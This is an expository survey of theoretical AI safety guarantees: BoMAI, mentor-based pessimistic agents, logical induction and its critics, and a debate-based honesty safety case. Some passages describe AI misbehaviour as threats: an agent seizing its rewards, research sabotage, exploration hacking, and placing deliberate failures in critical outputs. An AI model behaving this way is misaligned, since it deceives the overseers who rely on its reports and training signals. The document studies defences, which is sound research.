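An agent can also cause losses to other people. If it maximises reward and becomes powerful enough, its best plan may be to seize control of the rewards and keep anyone from interfering. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent, BoMAI, that is meant to have no reason to do this. The analysis is unbounded, since BoMAI would have to simulate the whole world.

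BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types observations and gives rewards. It maximises only the reward for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to zero, so BoMAI cannot increase the episode's reward by changing the outside world. To explore, it hands whole episodes over to a human mentor.

BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise, and it might adopt a model in which the reward is whatever a certain memory cell finally contains, even if somebody alters the cell after the door has opened. Such a model can fit all the data so far and still give BoMAI a reason to manipulate people outside. The design therefore penalises memory use by multiplying a model's initial weight by a factor β below 1 for every memory cell the model uses during an episode.

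The guarantees assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses. They also assume that any sufficiently accurate model that links rewards to the outside world in the dangerous way needs more memory than the true one. This second assumption has modest support from a public leaderboard for game-like tasks, where, among the better programs, those for larger environments used more memory.

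Given the first assumption, BoMAI's reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of calling on the mentor tends to zero. Given both assumptions, the probability that BoMAI uses only harmless models from some episode onward tends to 1 as β tends to zero. A smaller β makes eventual safety more likely, but it also penalises memory use more harshly, which can prolong the period in which BoMAI acts on a wrong model. Suppose the true model needs 100 more memory cells than a cruder one. With β = 1/2, the true model starts with a weight 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller, so BoMAI needs 100 bits of evidence to make up the difference. With β = 1/1,000, it needs almost 1,000 bits. The theorem does not limit what happens before then, and one dangerous episode might be enough to cause a disaster.

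### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives a safety guarantee that covers the agent's whole life. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a chosen share s of the total probability, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among these models. It defers to a mentor when every policy has a worst-case value of zero. It also defers at random when the mentor might do much better.

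The proof uses the idea behind the dogmatic prior to show how an agent can avoid causing an event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. Consider a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no data can favor the true model over this one. If s is high enough, the model stays on the list and the agent never causes the event. Nobody has to describe the catastrophe to the agent, though a program must be able to detect it within certain limits on time and memory.

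If the model's initial weight is w, the probability that the agent ever causes the event before the mentor has done so is at most (1 − s)/w. This bound is finite, but w may be tiny. If the model takes 1,020 bits to describe, w is about 10⁻³⁰⁷. With s = 95%, the bound is then around 10³⁰⁶, which is vacuous, and reducing it to 1% would require 1 − s to be about 10⁻³⁰⁹. Cohen and Hutter propose letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the data raise the weights of the true model and its variants. If that raises w to one in two million, s = 99.9999995% is enough for a 1% bound.

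Their results about performance are weaker. They prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of consulting the mentor tends to zero, but not how quickly either happens. They write, "Ideally, we would have finite bounds instead of merely asymptotic results." The only finite performance bounds they knew of for agents in general environments were on an agent's errors in predicting the results of its own policy, and they note that traps make ordinary regret bounds impossible.

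The pessimist can still improve on its mentor. In one example, a mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 1/2. The pessimist learns to choose the better action more than half the time. Since the mentor takes both actions, this doesn't require the pessimist to do anything unprecedented.

### A regret bound from an adviser

Kosoy bounds regret by using an adviser and assuming much simpler environments. Her agent knows that the true environment is one of N possibilities, each with finitely many states and actions. At any step, the agent can let the adviser act in its place. She assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and that, in every state, it has a probability greater than some ε of taking an action that is best in the long term.

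An adviser of this kind solves the problem of the two doors, because the agent delegates the choice and the adviser goes through the good door. More generally, the agent acts on its own only if, according to every hypothesis it still considers, the adviser might take the same action. It discards hypotheses whose probability has become very small, so it has a slight risk of discarding the true one.

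If γ is the discount factor, 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps the agent plans ahead. The average regret per step is at most

C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1))^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions, τ measures how many steps' worth of reward a recoverable mistake can cost, and C is a fixed constant. If the planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the average regret falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations rises only about tenfold.

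Kosoy does not calculate C. If it is 1, then with ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1 and τ = 10, the bound is vacuous until the planning horizon exceeds about 500 million steps, and it guarantees average regret below 10% only at a horizon of five trillion. The power of N is large partly because the bound covers the worst hypothesis instead of the average one, and later work might reduce it, as happened with the simplex method. The designer also has to fix the planning horizon in advance, because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

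The result depends mostly on the assumption about the adviser. Kosoy argues that this assumption is mild for any task that people can already do, because they know how to avoid the traps but cannot easily write that knowledge down. Cohen and colleagues add, in their paper on exploration, that a mentor might avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions because it is unfamiliar, even if the mentor could not recognise the danger. Watching the mentor act can then be safer than asking the mentor to veto bad plans.

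### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) combines explicit performance bounds with the general environments of the earlier papers. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. Once the agent has received high rewards for a long time, it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. Suppose L is 10 and the agent expects a value of 0.9 from carrying on as before. A new plan with a 99% chance of a value of 1 and a 1% chance of −10 has an expected value of only 0.89, so the agent rejects it.

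The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect falls to −1 or lower. It also does so at random to explore, starting a period of mentor control at step t with probability t^(−1/3). Each period lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.9, exploration alone puts mentors in control of about a fifth of the steps around step one million and about 3% around step one billion. That would be a lot of work for a human mentor, but a trusted program could also do it.

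The performance theorem bounds the expected sum, over the first T steps, of the squared shortfall of the agent's value relative to the best mentor's. The bound grows a little faster than T^(2/3), so the average shortfall tends to zero at a known rate. Because all the constants are explicit, the bound can be calculated for specific cases. With L = 10, γ = 0.9, a single mentor, and a true environment whose initial weight corresponds to a 1,000-bit program, the bound rules out no outcome until T reaches about 6.4 × 10¹⁶ steps, or two billion years at one action per second. If the true environment is instead one of ten equally likely possibilities, the bound becomes informative after about ten billion steps.

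Ebtekar and Cohen had to avoid an obstacle that Cohen and Hutter had identified. An agent that has seen only non-negative rewards should become confident that all future rewards will be non-negative, but with Solomonoff's weights this confidence can grow more slowly than any computable function. Ebtekar and Cohen's proof requires only confidence about the near future, which typically becomes high much earlier.

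The comparison with the mentors starts from wherever the agent is at each step, as in the definitions of asymptotic optimality. If the agent fell into a trap, the mentors would do no better from inside it, so the measured shortfall would be zero. The performance theorem therefore cannot show that the agent avoids traps.

What an agent may lose before the limit is reached depends on a separate safety theorem. If a short program can detect an event, the agent will not cause it through its own choices before a mentor has done so. Unlike the bound for the pessimistic agent, this guarantee does not weaken as the environment becomes more complex. But it does not cover events that only a long program can detect, and it does not prevent a mentor from leading the agent into a trap.

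## Logical induction judged by these tests

The rules of probability describe how to revise beliefs after an observation, but they don't allow uncertainty about logical facts. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact is provable, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. Anyone who obeys the rules must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted rules for a reasoner who knows how to work out the answer but hasn't had time to.

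### Prices, traders and exploitation

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each sentence and has to buy or sell shares at that price, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in *Stuff That's Happened*, called this a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures".

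A *deductive process* slowly supplies proofs. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most n characters from the standard axioms of arithmetic. The reasoner has to find good prices before the proofs arrive.

A *trader* is a program that bets against the prices. On day n it produces an order, a formula for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices so far. The trader is *efficiently computable* if it writes the order in time polynomial in n. A small change in the prices must change the order only slightly. Without this rule, a trader could win at every price on a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, by buying it below 50 cents and selling it otherwise. Under the rule, a trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

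Shares in unproved sentences have no settled value, so the definition of success covers every *plausible world*. A plausible world labels every sentence true or false in a way that agrees with the proofs so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never has more than $5 at risk, and from then on it gains 50 cents every day. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents cost $5. Once someone proves that at least one of them is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

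A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. An old argument holds that people should obey the rules of probability because a bookmaker could otherwise offer them a set of bets that together are certain to lose. Finding such bets may require knowing logical facts that are very hard to discover, so Garrabrant and colleagues use a weaker standard, which requires protection only from bookmakers who work in polynomial time.

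### How the algorithm sets its prices

With one trader and one sentence, finding a safe price is easy. If the trader orders 10 × (0.6 − p) shares at a price of p dollars, it orders nothing at $0.60. If it buys at every price, the algorithm charges $1, and a share that costs $1 can never make a profit.

With many sentences, the trader's order for one may depend on the prices of the others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem still guarantees that prices exist at which the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing. The algorithm tries combinations of fractions as prices until it finds some close enough to these that the order on day n can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Over all days, these gains add up to at most $1.

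The algorithm defends against infinitely many traders by merging them into one. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could push the trader's losses past that budget. Without budgets, one trader's unlimited losses could hide another's unlimited gains when their orders are added together. No general method can determine in advance how large a budget a trader needs, so the algorithm runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The copy of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2^(−k−b) and joins on day k.

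With these weights, all the copies together can lose at most $2. The merged trader can gain at most $1, so any one trader's weighted gain is at most $3. No trader can therefore gain without limit while its losses stay limited.

Every step is computable, but the search for prices is very slow. Even 100 sentences priced in whole cents have about 10²⁰⁰ possible combinations of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter definition of efficiency, such as a limit of n² steps, would give faster inductors that learn fewer patterns.

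### What the criterion implies

The proofs of the main theorems all show that if prices lacked the property in question, some efficiently computable trader could exploit them.

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining more than 20 cents each time.

*Coherence in the limit.* The limiting prices obey the rules of probability. The limiting price is $1 for every theorem and $0 for every sentence that the axioms refute. If two sentences exclude each other, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between $0 and $1.

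*Timely learning.* Some sequences of theorems are easy to write down but hard to prove. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Statement n is that the program outputs one of these numbers on input n. The only way to prove a statement may be to run the program, which might take 1 day for the first statement, 10 for the second, 100 for the third and so on. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of statement n on day n still tends to $1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could buy a statement whenever its price was too low, wait for the proof, collect the winnings and repeat. They compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

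"Timely" here means early compared with the proofs. The definition puts no limit on how long the convergence may take.

*Self-trust.* A logical inductor learns to defer to its later opinions. Suppose each sentence n in a sequence is paired with a day f(n) later than day n. On day n, the inductor's probability for sentence n, conditional on its giving that sentence a probability above 80% on day f(n), is at least 80%, apart from a shortfall that tends to zero as n grows. But this theorem is also only about the limit, so it provides no reason to trust the opinions of day 1,000 more than those of day 10.

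Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that, in general, a logical inductor's average bias comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. An example shows why they don't prove that it stays there. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block is assigned a very late digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false otherwise. A probability of 50% is right for each sentence, but after a block of a billion true ones, a reasoner who always said 50% looks badly calibrated. The average bias does converge to zero if it converges at all, or if the inductor can find out how each prediction turned out before making the next.

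### Why the combination was in doubt

In 2012, Abram Demski had already described a computable procedure that is coherent in the limit. A reasoner can be right about theorems in the limit even more easily, by giving every sentence a probability of 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof is found. But this reasoner never anticipates a proof. Timely learning rules out this obvious bad solution, as Shannon's theorem ruled out repetition.

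Two earlier results also gave reason to doubt that any computable process could have all the properties. Haim Gaifman had proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a general law, and no exceptions, should become certain of it. Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable process can approach beliefs that meet this condition while also avoiding unjustified certainty and satisfying a very weak form of consistency. Self-trust looked equally doubtful, because Kurt Gödel had shown in the 1930s that a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

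Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen desirable properties from the literature, and their algorithm has twelve of them. Two of these, that the process be computable and that no efficient trader can exploit it, imply the other ten. The algorithm gives up Gaifman's condition, that confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as its instances are confirmed. If Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true but impossible to prove from the axioms, the algorithm would keep its price below some figure less than $1, however many even numbers passed the test. The algorithm is also inefficient, and it cannot direct its effort to the questions that matter for a decision.

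As an existence proof, then, the theorem settles something that was in real doubt, unlike the convergence of the search through the fractions.

### What the criterion leaves open

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the criterion is *closed under finite perturbations*. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, one is a logical inductor if and only if the other is.

The proof is easiest to see when only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any one day. Suppose a logical inductor's prices are altered up to day N, and some trader exploits the altered market. A second trader, with the altered prices written into its program, could wait until after day N and then place the same orders as the first. Its net worth in the original market would differ from the first trader's in the altered market only by the value of the first trader's orders up to day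 N. Those orders cover a fixed number of shares, so the difference is bounded. The second trader would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible.

One can thus price every sentence, including "1 + 1 = 2", at 50 cents for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days and still have a logical inductor. All the theorems about convergence, timely learning and self-trust apply to it. The estimator that starts by reporting 42 has the same defect. No property that holds for all logical inductors can restrict the prices on any given day.

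The criterion also excludes some prices that look ideal. If a market could post an inductor's limiting prices from day one and never change them, a trader could exploit it using sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. In a simple case, infinitely many such sentences are independent of one another and each is priced at 50 cents, so a share of the claim that the first n are all true costs 2^(−n) dollars. The trader buys one share of this claim on each day n. It never spends more than $1 in total, but in the world where all the sentences are true, its shares are worth n dollars after n days. A real inductor would raise its prices in response.

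Few people would regard the fixed prices as worse than 10¹⁰⁰ days of nonsense. The fixed prices fail because the definition counts gains in worlds that nobody will ever confirm or rule out. A later unpublished result, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, reportedly makes this oddity less important. A weaker criterion allows fixed prices, but any method that meets it for every possible deductive process also meets the original one.

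### The argument over uniformity

The 2017 thread began when Tarn Fletcher linked to a critical essay whose author gave his name as Rob. Rob argued that the criterion is too weak to pick out algorithms that do well in any finite time, not that the algorithm was slow. The criterion depends on whether a trader can gain without limit, but not on how soon the prices stop the gains. Each theorem relies on its own traders, so the convergence is only pointwise.

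He added that one could stop admitting new traders after some unimaginably large number, which would violate the criterion without changing any price that anyone would ever see. Kosoy replied that the guarantee would still hold against the traders already admitted, and that a particular theorem needs only one trader for each sequence of sentences and each tolerance. Rob answered that the published theorems assume no efficient trader can exploit the market, so someone would have to work out which properties still held.

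The theorem on finite perturbations supports Rob on the main point. If we know only that a market is a logical inductor, we can't infer anything about its prices this year.

Kosoy defended the lack of a uniform waiting time as unavoidable. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for a trillion observations, no method can tell them apart before then. People also need longer to notice a complicated pattern than a simple one. She pointed out that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem on merging opinions gives no convergence rates either, and that researchers have cited it hundreds of times.

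Her argument rules out a single waiting time for all hypotheses, but not one that depends on the hypothesis in a known way, as in structural risk minimization. Such a bound would address much of Rob's complaint.

Eisenstat gave a more specific reason why it is unreasonable to require uniformity. A uniform guarantee might say, for example, that after a certain day no trader can increase its wealth by more than 1%. But a trader's program can contain facts that take a very long time to compute. Suppose a long calculation will produce a three-digit number, and nothing favours one answer over another. A share that pays $1 if a given answer is correct then costs about a tenth of a cent, and a trader with the right answer built in can multiply its stake by 1,000. There are always harder calculations, so some trader can make this gain however late the day. The gain does not show that the prices were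 unreasonable.

Eisenstat also thought that Rob undervalued protection against a few traders. One efficient trader can look for inconsistencies among a growing number of sentences, try many proof strategies and bet on many statistical patterns at once. Once that trader can make no further profit, the prices are good in all these respects.

Rob took the difficulty as evidence against the framework. Efficient traders and exploitation were new concepts that Garrabrant and colleagues had chosen, so critics could question the choice. He argued that if these concepts allow only a weak guarantee, and not the obvious stronger one, they may be the wrong way to describe good reasoning.

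### No computable rate, even in principle

Alex Mennen thought the lack of a convergence rate was more worrying for logical induction than for most of theoretical computer science. He granted that a polynomial-time algorithm with a large exponent can be encouraging. But he thought logical induction was more like an exponential-time algorithm for a problem that provably has no polynomial-time solution, which would not be evidence that a practical solution exists.

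His argument covers all sentences, including those that the axioms leave open. Suppose an algorithm could calculate every limiting price to within 25 cents. The sentences it estimates at above 50 cents would include every theorem, whose limiting price is $1, and no refutable sentence, whose limiting price is zero. The algorithm would therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which logicians have proved no algorithm can do.

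Mennen compared logical induction to a randomized algorithm that gives the right answer only slightly more often than a coin toss. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer works in principle, but if its advantage over a coin toss is 2^(−100), this takes around 2²⁰⁰ repetitions, or about 10⁶⁰. Similarly, better engineering might make each day of logical induction fast to compute but still leave far too many days to run.

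He accepted that timely learning and similar properties could make early prices useful even when those prices are far from their limits. But these properties also hold only "eventually", with no stated time by which they must hold.

Kosoy answered that she cared more about forecasting than about formal logic. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), her paper, adapts the betting method to sequences of observations. An *incomplete model* describes only part of what will happen, for instance that every second digit is zero. A gambler who knows only this can bet on those digits and leave the others alone. Kosoy proves that if the true source satisfies any model on a given infinite list, the forecasts converge to agreement with that model. This generalizes results for Bayesian forecasters, who normally need a complete hypothesis about the source, but her form of convergence is weaker than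 the merging of opinions.

Mennen's proof depends on facts about provability, so it doesn't apply to forecasting, where someone who predicts tomorrow's digit learns the answer tomorrow. Rob's objection still applies, because the published forecasting theorem is also pointwise.

### A limit on each trader's winnings

Eisenstat suggested asking for a different kind of uniformity. One can look for a simple limit on how much each trader can ever gain, as in a mistake bound, instead of a date by which all gains stop. He pointed out that the algorithm already has this property, although the paper does not state it, and that the limit depends on each trader's starting wealth.

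The limit follows from the weights in the construction. If the kth trader never has as much as $1 at risk, the budgets do not restrict it, so all its copies behave alike, and their combined weight is 2⁻ᵏ. The merged trader gains at most $1 and the other traders' copies together lose at most $2, so the kth trader can gain at most 3 × 2ᵏ dollars after it joins.

This can be a strong guarantee. Suppose the 20th trader has joined, the proof that 1 + 1 = 2 has appeared, and the price of that sentence is still 50 cents. If this trader stakes all its money on the sentence each day, its money doubles daily. But it can gain at most about $3.1 million, so the price can stay at 50 cents for at most 21 more days. The market that kept the price at 50 cents for 10¹⁰⁰ days meets the criterion but breaks this limit. Rob is therefore right that the criterion guarantees nothing at finite times, but the algorithm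 Garrabrant and colleagues constructed does better than the criterion requires.

Kosoy stated a general inequality of the same kind in the thread. Let ξ(k) be the weight of gambler k and ζ(c) the weight of a budget of c, with each set of weights adding up to 1. If the gambler's losses stay below b, its gains are at most

(Σ ζ(c) · c) / (ξ(k) · Σ_{c>b} ζ(c)).

The numerator is the average budget, and the sum in the denominator is the share of budgets too large to restrict the gambler. For a fixed risk, the limit is therefore inversely proportional to the gambler's weight.

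To see how such a limit affects learning, suppose a trader knows a pattern of true statements that the market prices at 90 cents each. The trader stakes almost all its money on one statement, waits for the proof, and repeats this with the next. Each round increases its wealth by about a ninth. The table shows how many rounds it can win before reaching the algorithm's limit, under two ways of weighting the traders.

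| Trader's place in the list | Largest gain if each weight is half the previous one | Rounds | Largest gain with weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $6 | 18 | $6 | 18 |
| 10th | $3,072 | 76 | $330 | 55 |
| 1,000th | about $3 × 10³⁰¹ | 6,589 | $3 million | 141 |
| 1,000,000th | about $10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ | 6.6 million | $3 trillion | 272 |

The limits on traders' gains are enormous, but a trader that reinvests its winnings reaches its limit quickly. If each trader in the list has half the weight of the one before it, the number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to the trader's place in the list. The bound on the errors of Solomonoff's predictor likewise grows roughly in proportion to program length.

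The important difference is how soon feedback arrives. Solomonoff's predictor sees the next bit right after each forecast, while a trader in mathematical sentences may have to wait a very long time for a proof. In the earlier example, proofs arrive on days 1, 10, 100 and so on. A trader that buys the second statement on day 2 gets its money back on day 10. If it then buys the tenth statement, it has to wait until day one billion, and if it buys the billionth statement that day, the proof arrives on day 10^999,999,999. Traders that spread their money over many statements get results more often, but even they cannot have more than ten settled bets by day one billion. The 18th proof arrives on day 10¹⁷, after about 270 trillion years, so even the first trader in the list, which can win only 18 rounds, need not have corrected the prices by then.

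The limit on winnings is thus most useful where answers arrive soon after the predictions. That supports Kosoy's preference for forecasting over formal logic.

### Whether the order of traders does the work

Rob replied that the inequality's value depends on the order and weights of the traders. If nobody fixes these, any guarantee has to hold even for a list that begins with a vast number of useless strategies. Structural risk minimization works in practice because somebody puts the classes in a sensible order. Rob accepted that a good order might make the algorithm work well, but he thought the order would then deserve the credit, and the criterion would at most be a check for gross defects.

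Kosoy agreed that the order matters, but considered it a prior like any other. One can rank traders by the length of their programs, as Solomonoff did with hypotheses, because simple patterns are more likely to be useful than complicated ones. A trader with a 1,000-bit program would then have a weight of about 2^(−1000), the same as the 1,000th trader in the table with halving weights, and could win about 6,600 rounds at 90 cents. Kosoy did not know whether changing the programming language would make much difference. For Solomonoff's predictor the effect is at most a constant, but translating a program also changes its running time, and efficient traders have time limits.

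Ranking traders by length is not enough if they still join one per day. There are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than 1,000 bits, so a 1,000-bit trader might not join until about day 10³⁰¹. The delay comes from the construction, which could be changed. Kosoy noted that the gamblers she used make bets of limited size, so she could have included all of them from the start.

By the end of the exchange, Kosoy accepted that the guarantee for all traders is too weak by itself, and Rob accepted that ideas from the construction might lead to good algorithms. They still disagreed about how much the theorem contributes. Rob said that seeing the theorem had not made him any more optimistic about the construction. Kosoy thought that proving a weak property that is hard to obtain was a necessary step towards stronger ones.

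### Rates and practical versions

Eisenstat doubted that any practical algorithm would look much like a logical inductor, because finding a fixed point every day takes too much computation. Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved one of the theorems that support this doubt in 1989. They showed that if a method can only evaluate a continuous function at chosen points, the number of evaluations it needs to find an approximate fixed point may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

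The difficulty disappears when a forecaster has to price only one yes-or-no event at a time. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer used this in 2005 in *defensive forecasting*, a precursor of logical induction. Their method chooses a probability at which a given betting strategy cannot make money. With a single price, repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1 finds that probability, and twenty halvings give an accuracy of one in a million. Vovk also proved explicit bounds on the forecasts' average calibration error, which shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Defensive forecasting therefore has both the speed and the rate that logical induction lacks. The bounds apply to forecasts of events whose outcomes arrive one after another, so they do not cover conjectures that may never be settled.

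In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer replaced the search for prices with an auction. Their agent faces a series of decisions. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, and hypotheses bid for control with virtual money. The winner pays its bid and keeps the reward its recommendation earns, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. The agent has to keep testing hypotheses that promise more than it expects, but may ignore those whose promises fail.

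The auction needs no fixed points and takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses themselves. It also lets the agent make decisions, which logical induction cannot do. It therefore answers Eisenstat's objection about the computation required and satisfies one of the desiderata that Garrabrant and colleagues had left open. It does not answer Rob's objection, because its definition of rationality is also asymptotic and allows any behaviour over a finite number of decisions.

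Kosoy predicted in the thread that forecasts based on incomplete models would have cumulative error bounds like those in regret theory. She later proved bounds of this type for decisions. Her *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with only an incomplete model of what each produces. An adversary may pick any outcome distribution the model allows. The agent's regret is measured against the best result it could guarantee if it knew the true model. For certain classes of models, this regret has an explicit upper bound that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Alexander Appel and Kosoy, extends the approach to a broader family of decision problems and also proves lower bounds.

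These theorems give the kind of bound the critics wanted, one that holds for every case in a class. They require that the class of models have enough structure and that the agent get feedback after each round. Neither condition holds for the prices of arbitrary mathematical sentences, and Mennen's argument rules out a computable rate that covers all of those sentences. A bound for some restricted family of conjectures is still possible, but it would have to account for how long their proofs take to arrive.

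## Asymptotic guarantees in arguments for AI safety

The UK government's AI Security Institute wants to use asymptotic guarantees to argue that trained AI systems are safe. Its alignment team's research agenda, published in May 2025, defines such a guarantee as a proof that a process will meet some specification if it has enough resources, such as training time, network capacity or good human data. The team sees this as a middle course between experiments on current models, which may be too weak as evidence about much more capable ones, and formal verification of a whole system, which may be too hard. Since such a proof doesn't show that a particular training run had enough resources, the team wants to add evidence that training really converges.

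It chose to start with honesty because a deceptive system could hide its other faults, whereas people could ask an honest one whether a plan might cause harm. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out what would be needed to argue that a system is honest. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. They don't think anybody could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques, and they wrote the sketch to find out what is missing.

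### What debate can prove

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems argue about the answer to a question, and a human judge who could not have answered it alone decides which one wins the reward. The method works if exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

A debate saves the judge work because it follows only one path through an argument. Suppose a claim rests on ten subclaims, each of these on ten more, and so on for 20 levels. To check the whole argument, a judge would have to read 10²⁰ statements at the bottom level. In a debate, one side attacks the subclaim it considers weakest, the other defends it, and after 20 rounds the judge has a single statement to check. If both sides have unlimited computing power and can cross-examine each other, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle every question in NEXP,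 a class that includes questions whose answers have exponentially long proofs, such as 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a question of 100 symbols.

This theorem assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw in any false argument. With limited computing power, a dishonest debater can use an *obfuscated argument*, one that both sides know is flawed although neither can find the flaw. For example, both debaters may know from a quick test that a 600-digit number is not prime, so it must have a prime factor below 10³⁰⁰. The judge cannot run the test, so the dishonest debater claims that no such factor exists, divides the numbers up to 10³⁰⁰ into ten ranges, and asks which range is supposed to contain one. To answer, the honest debater would have to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time.

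UK AISI concludes that in some debate games honesty is intractably harder than deception, so training would not converge to even an approximately honest strategy. The earlier theorem remains true, but "enough resources" would mean an exponential amount of computing power.

The safety case therefore relies on a newer protocol, *prover–estimator debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in June 2025. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the example of the ten ranges, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of not containing the factor, without having to find it. A prover who doesn't know where the factor is cannot show that any of these estimates is badly wrong. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that,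 under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with computing power comparable to its opponent's.

The most important assumption is *stability*, which means that small changes in the probabilities do not change the answer. A conclusion that needs all of 1,000 independent steps to be correct is unstable. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, the conclusion has a 0.004% chance, but at 99.9% per step it has a 37% chance. A conclusion that needs only most of the steps to be correct is practically certain in both cases. According to Buhl and colleagues, the protocol gives no answer to an unstable question, so instability makes it less useful but not less safe. They have no evidence yet about how many research questions are stable.

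The efficiency requirement could also be too loose in practice, because the safety case lets the estimator use more computing power than the prover by a polynomial factor of any degree.

### The four claims of the safety case

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for AI research. One copy advises the staff but cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection, where it receives a question, runs for perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a report that would have taken people one to two weeks. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results.

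To argue that this is safe, the company would have to defend four claims.

| Claim | What a proof could supply | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the system close to the best strategies for the debate game | Such strategies exist and are efficient | Training has found them |
| A system that plays those strategies is rarely wrong | Debate gives nearly the same answers as an examination of every possible argument | That examination would find the truth, and the human judges are accurate enough |
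| The error rate stays low while the system is in use | A regret bound for continued training | The company retrains every copy often enough |
| The remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | The number of errors to expect in one run | The number of errors that sabotage would take |

A proof that efficient strategies exist does not show that training will find them, and the proof that some neural network approximates a given function has the same gap. The company could observe that the reward has stopped rising, but *exploration hacking* could also cause this. If a system never tries a certain line of argument, it never receives a reward for it, so training cannot reinforce it. A debater that deliberately avoided its best arguments would produce the same flat reward curve as one that had already found them.

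One proposed check is to keep training one debater while holding the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly drops, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. Another check is to train a model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of reliable guarantees here a major gap. UK AISI adds that standard learning theory proves convergence to a near-optimum only for *convex* problems, where the error surface is shaped like a bowl and every downhill path leads to the bottom. Neural networks don't have such a surface, and the team hopes that newer mathematics, such as singular learning theory, will cover them.

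The claim that good debaters are rarely wrong also needs to be tested in experiments. Debate has helped judges in studies where the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far it has not reliably helped when the difference in information was small or absent. Some truths about research may also be hard to defend step by step, because an experienced researcher's judgement comes from many past cases instead of a chain of arguments. Conversely, a debater might win with a false claim by using a word in different senses in different subclaims. Cross-examination would catch this, but prover–estimator debate doesn't.

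### One failure in a million

Even if every part of this works, the guarantee is a success rate of 1 − ε for some small ε. If ε is one in a million, a billion outputs contain about 1,000 failures. The danger depends on which outputs fail.

Suppose that one output in 10,000 is critical, meaning that a mistake in it would do serious harm. If failures are independent of what is at stake, the 100,000 critical outputs contain 0.1 failures on average, so there is about a 90% chance that all of them are correct. But a system that could choose when to fail could put all 1,000 failures in critical outputs without exceeding its error rate.

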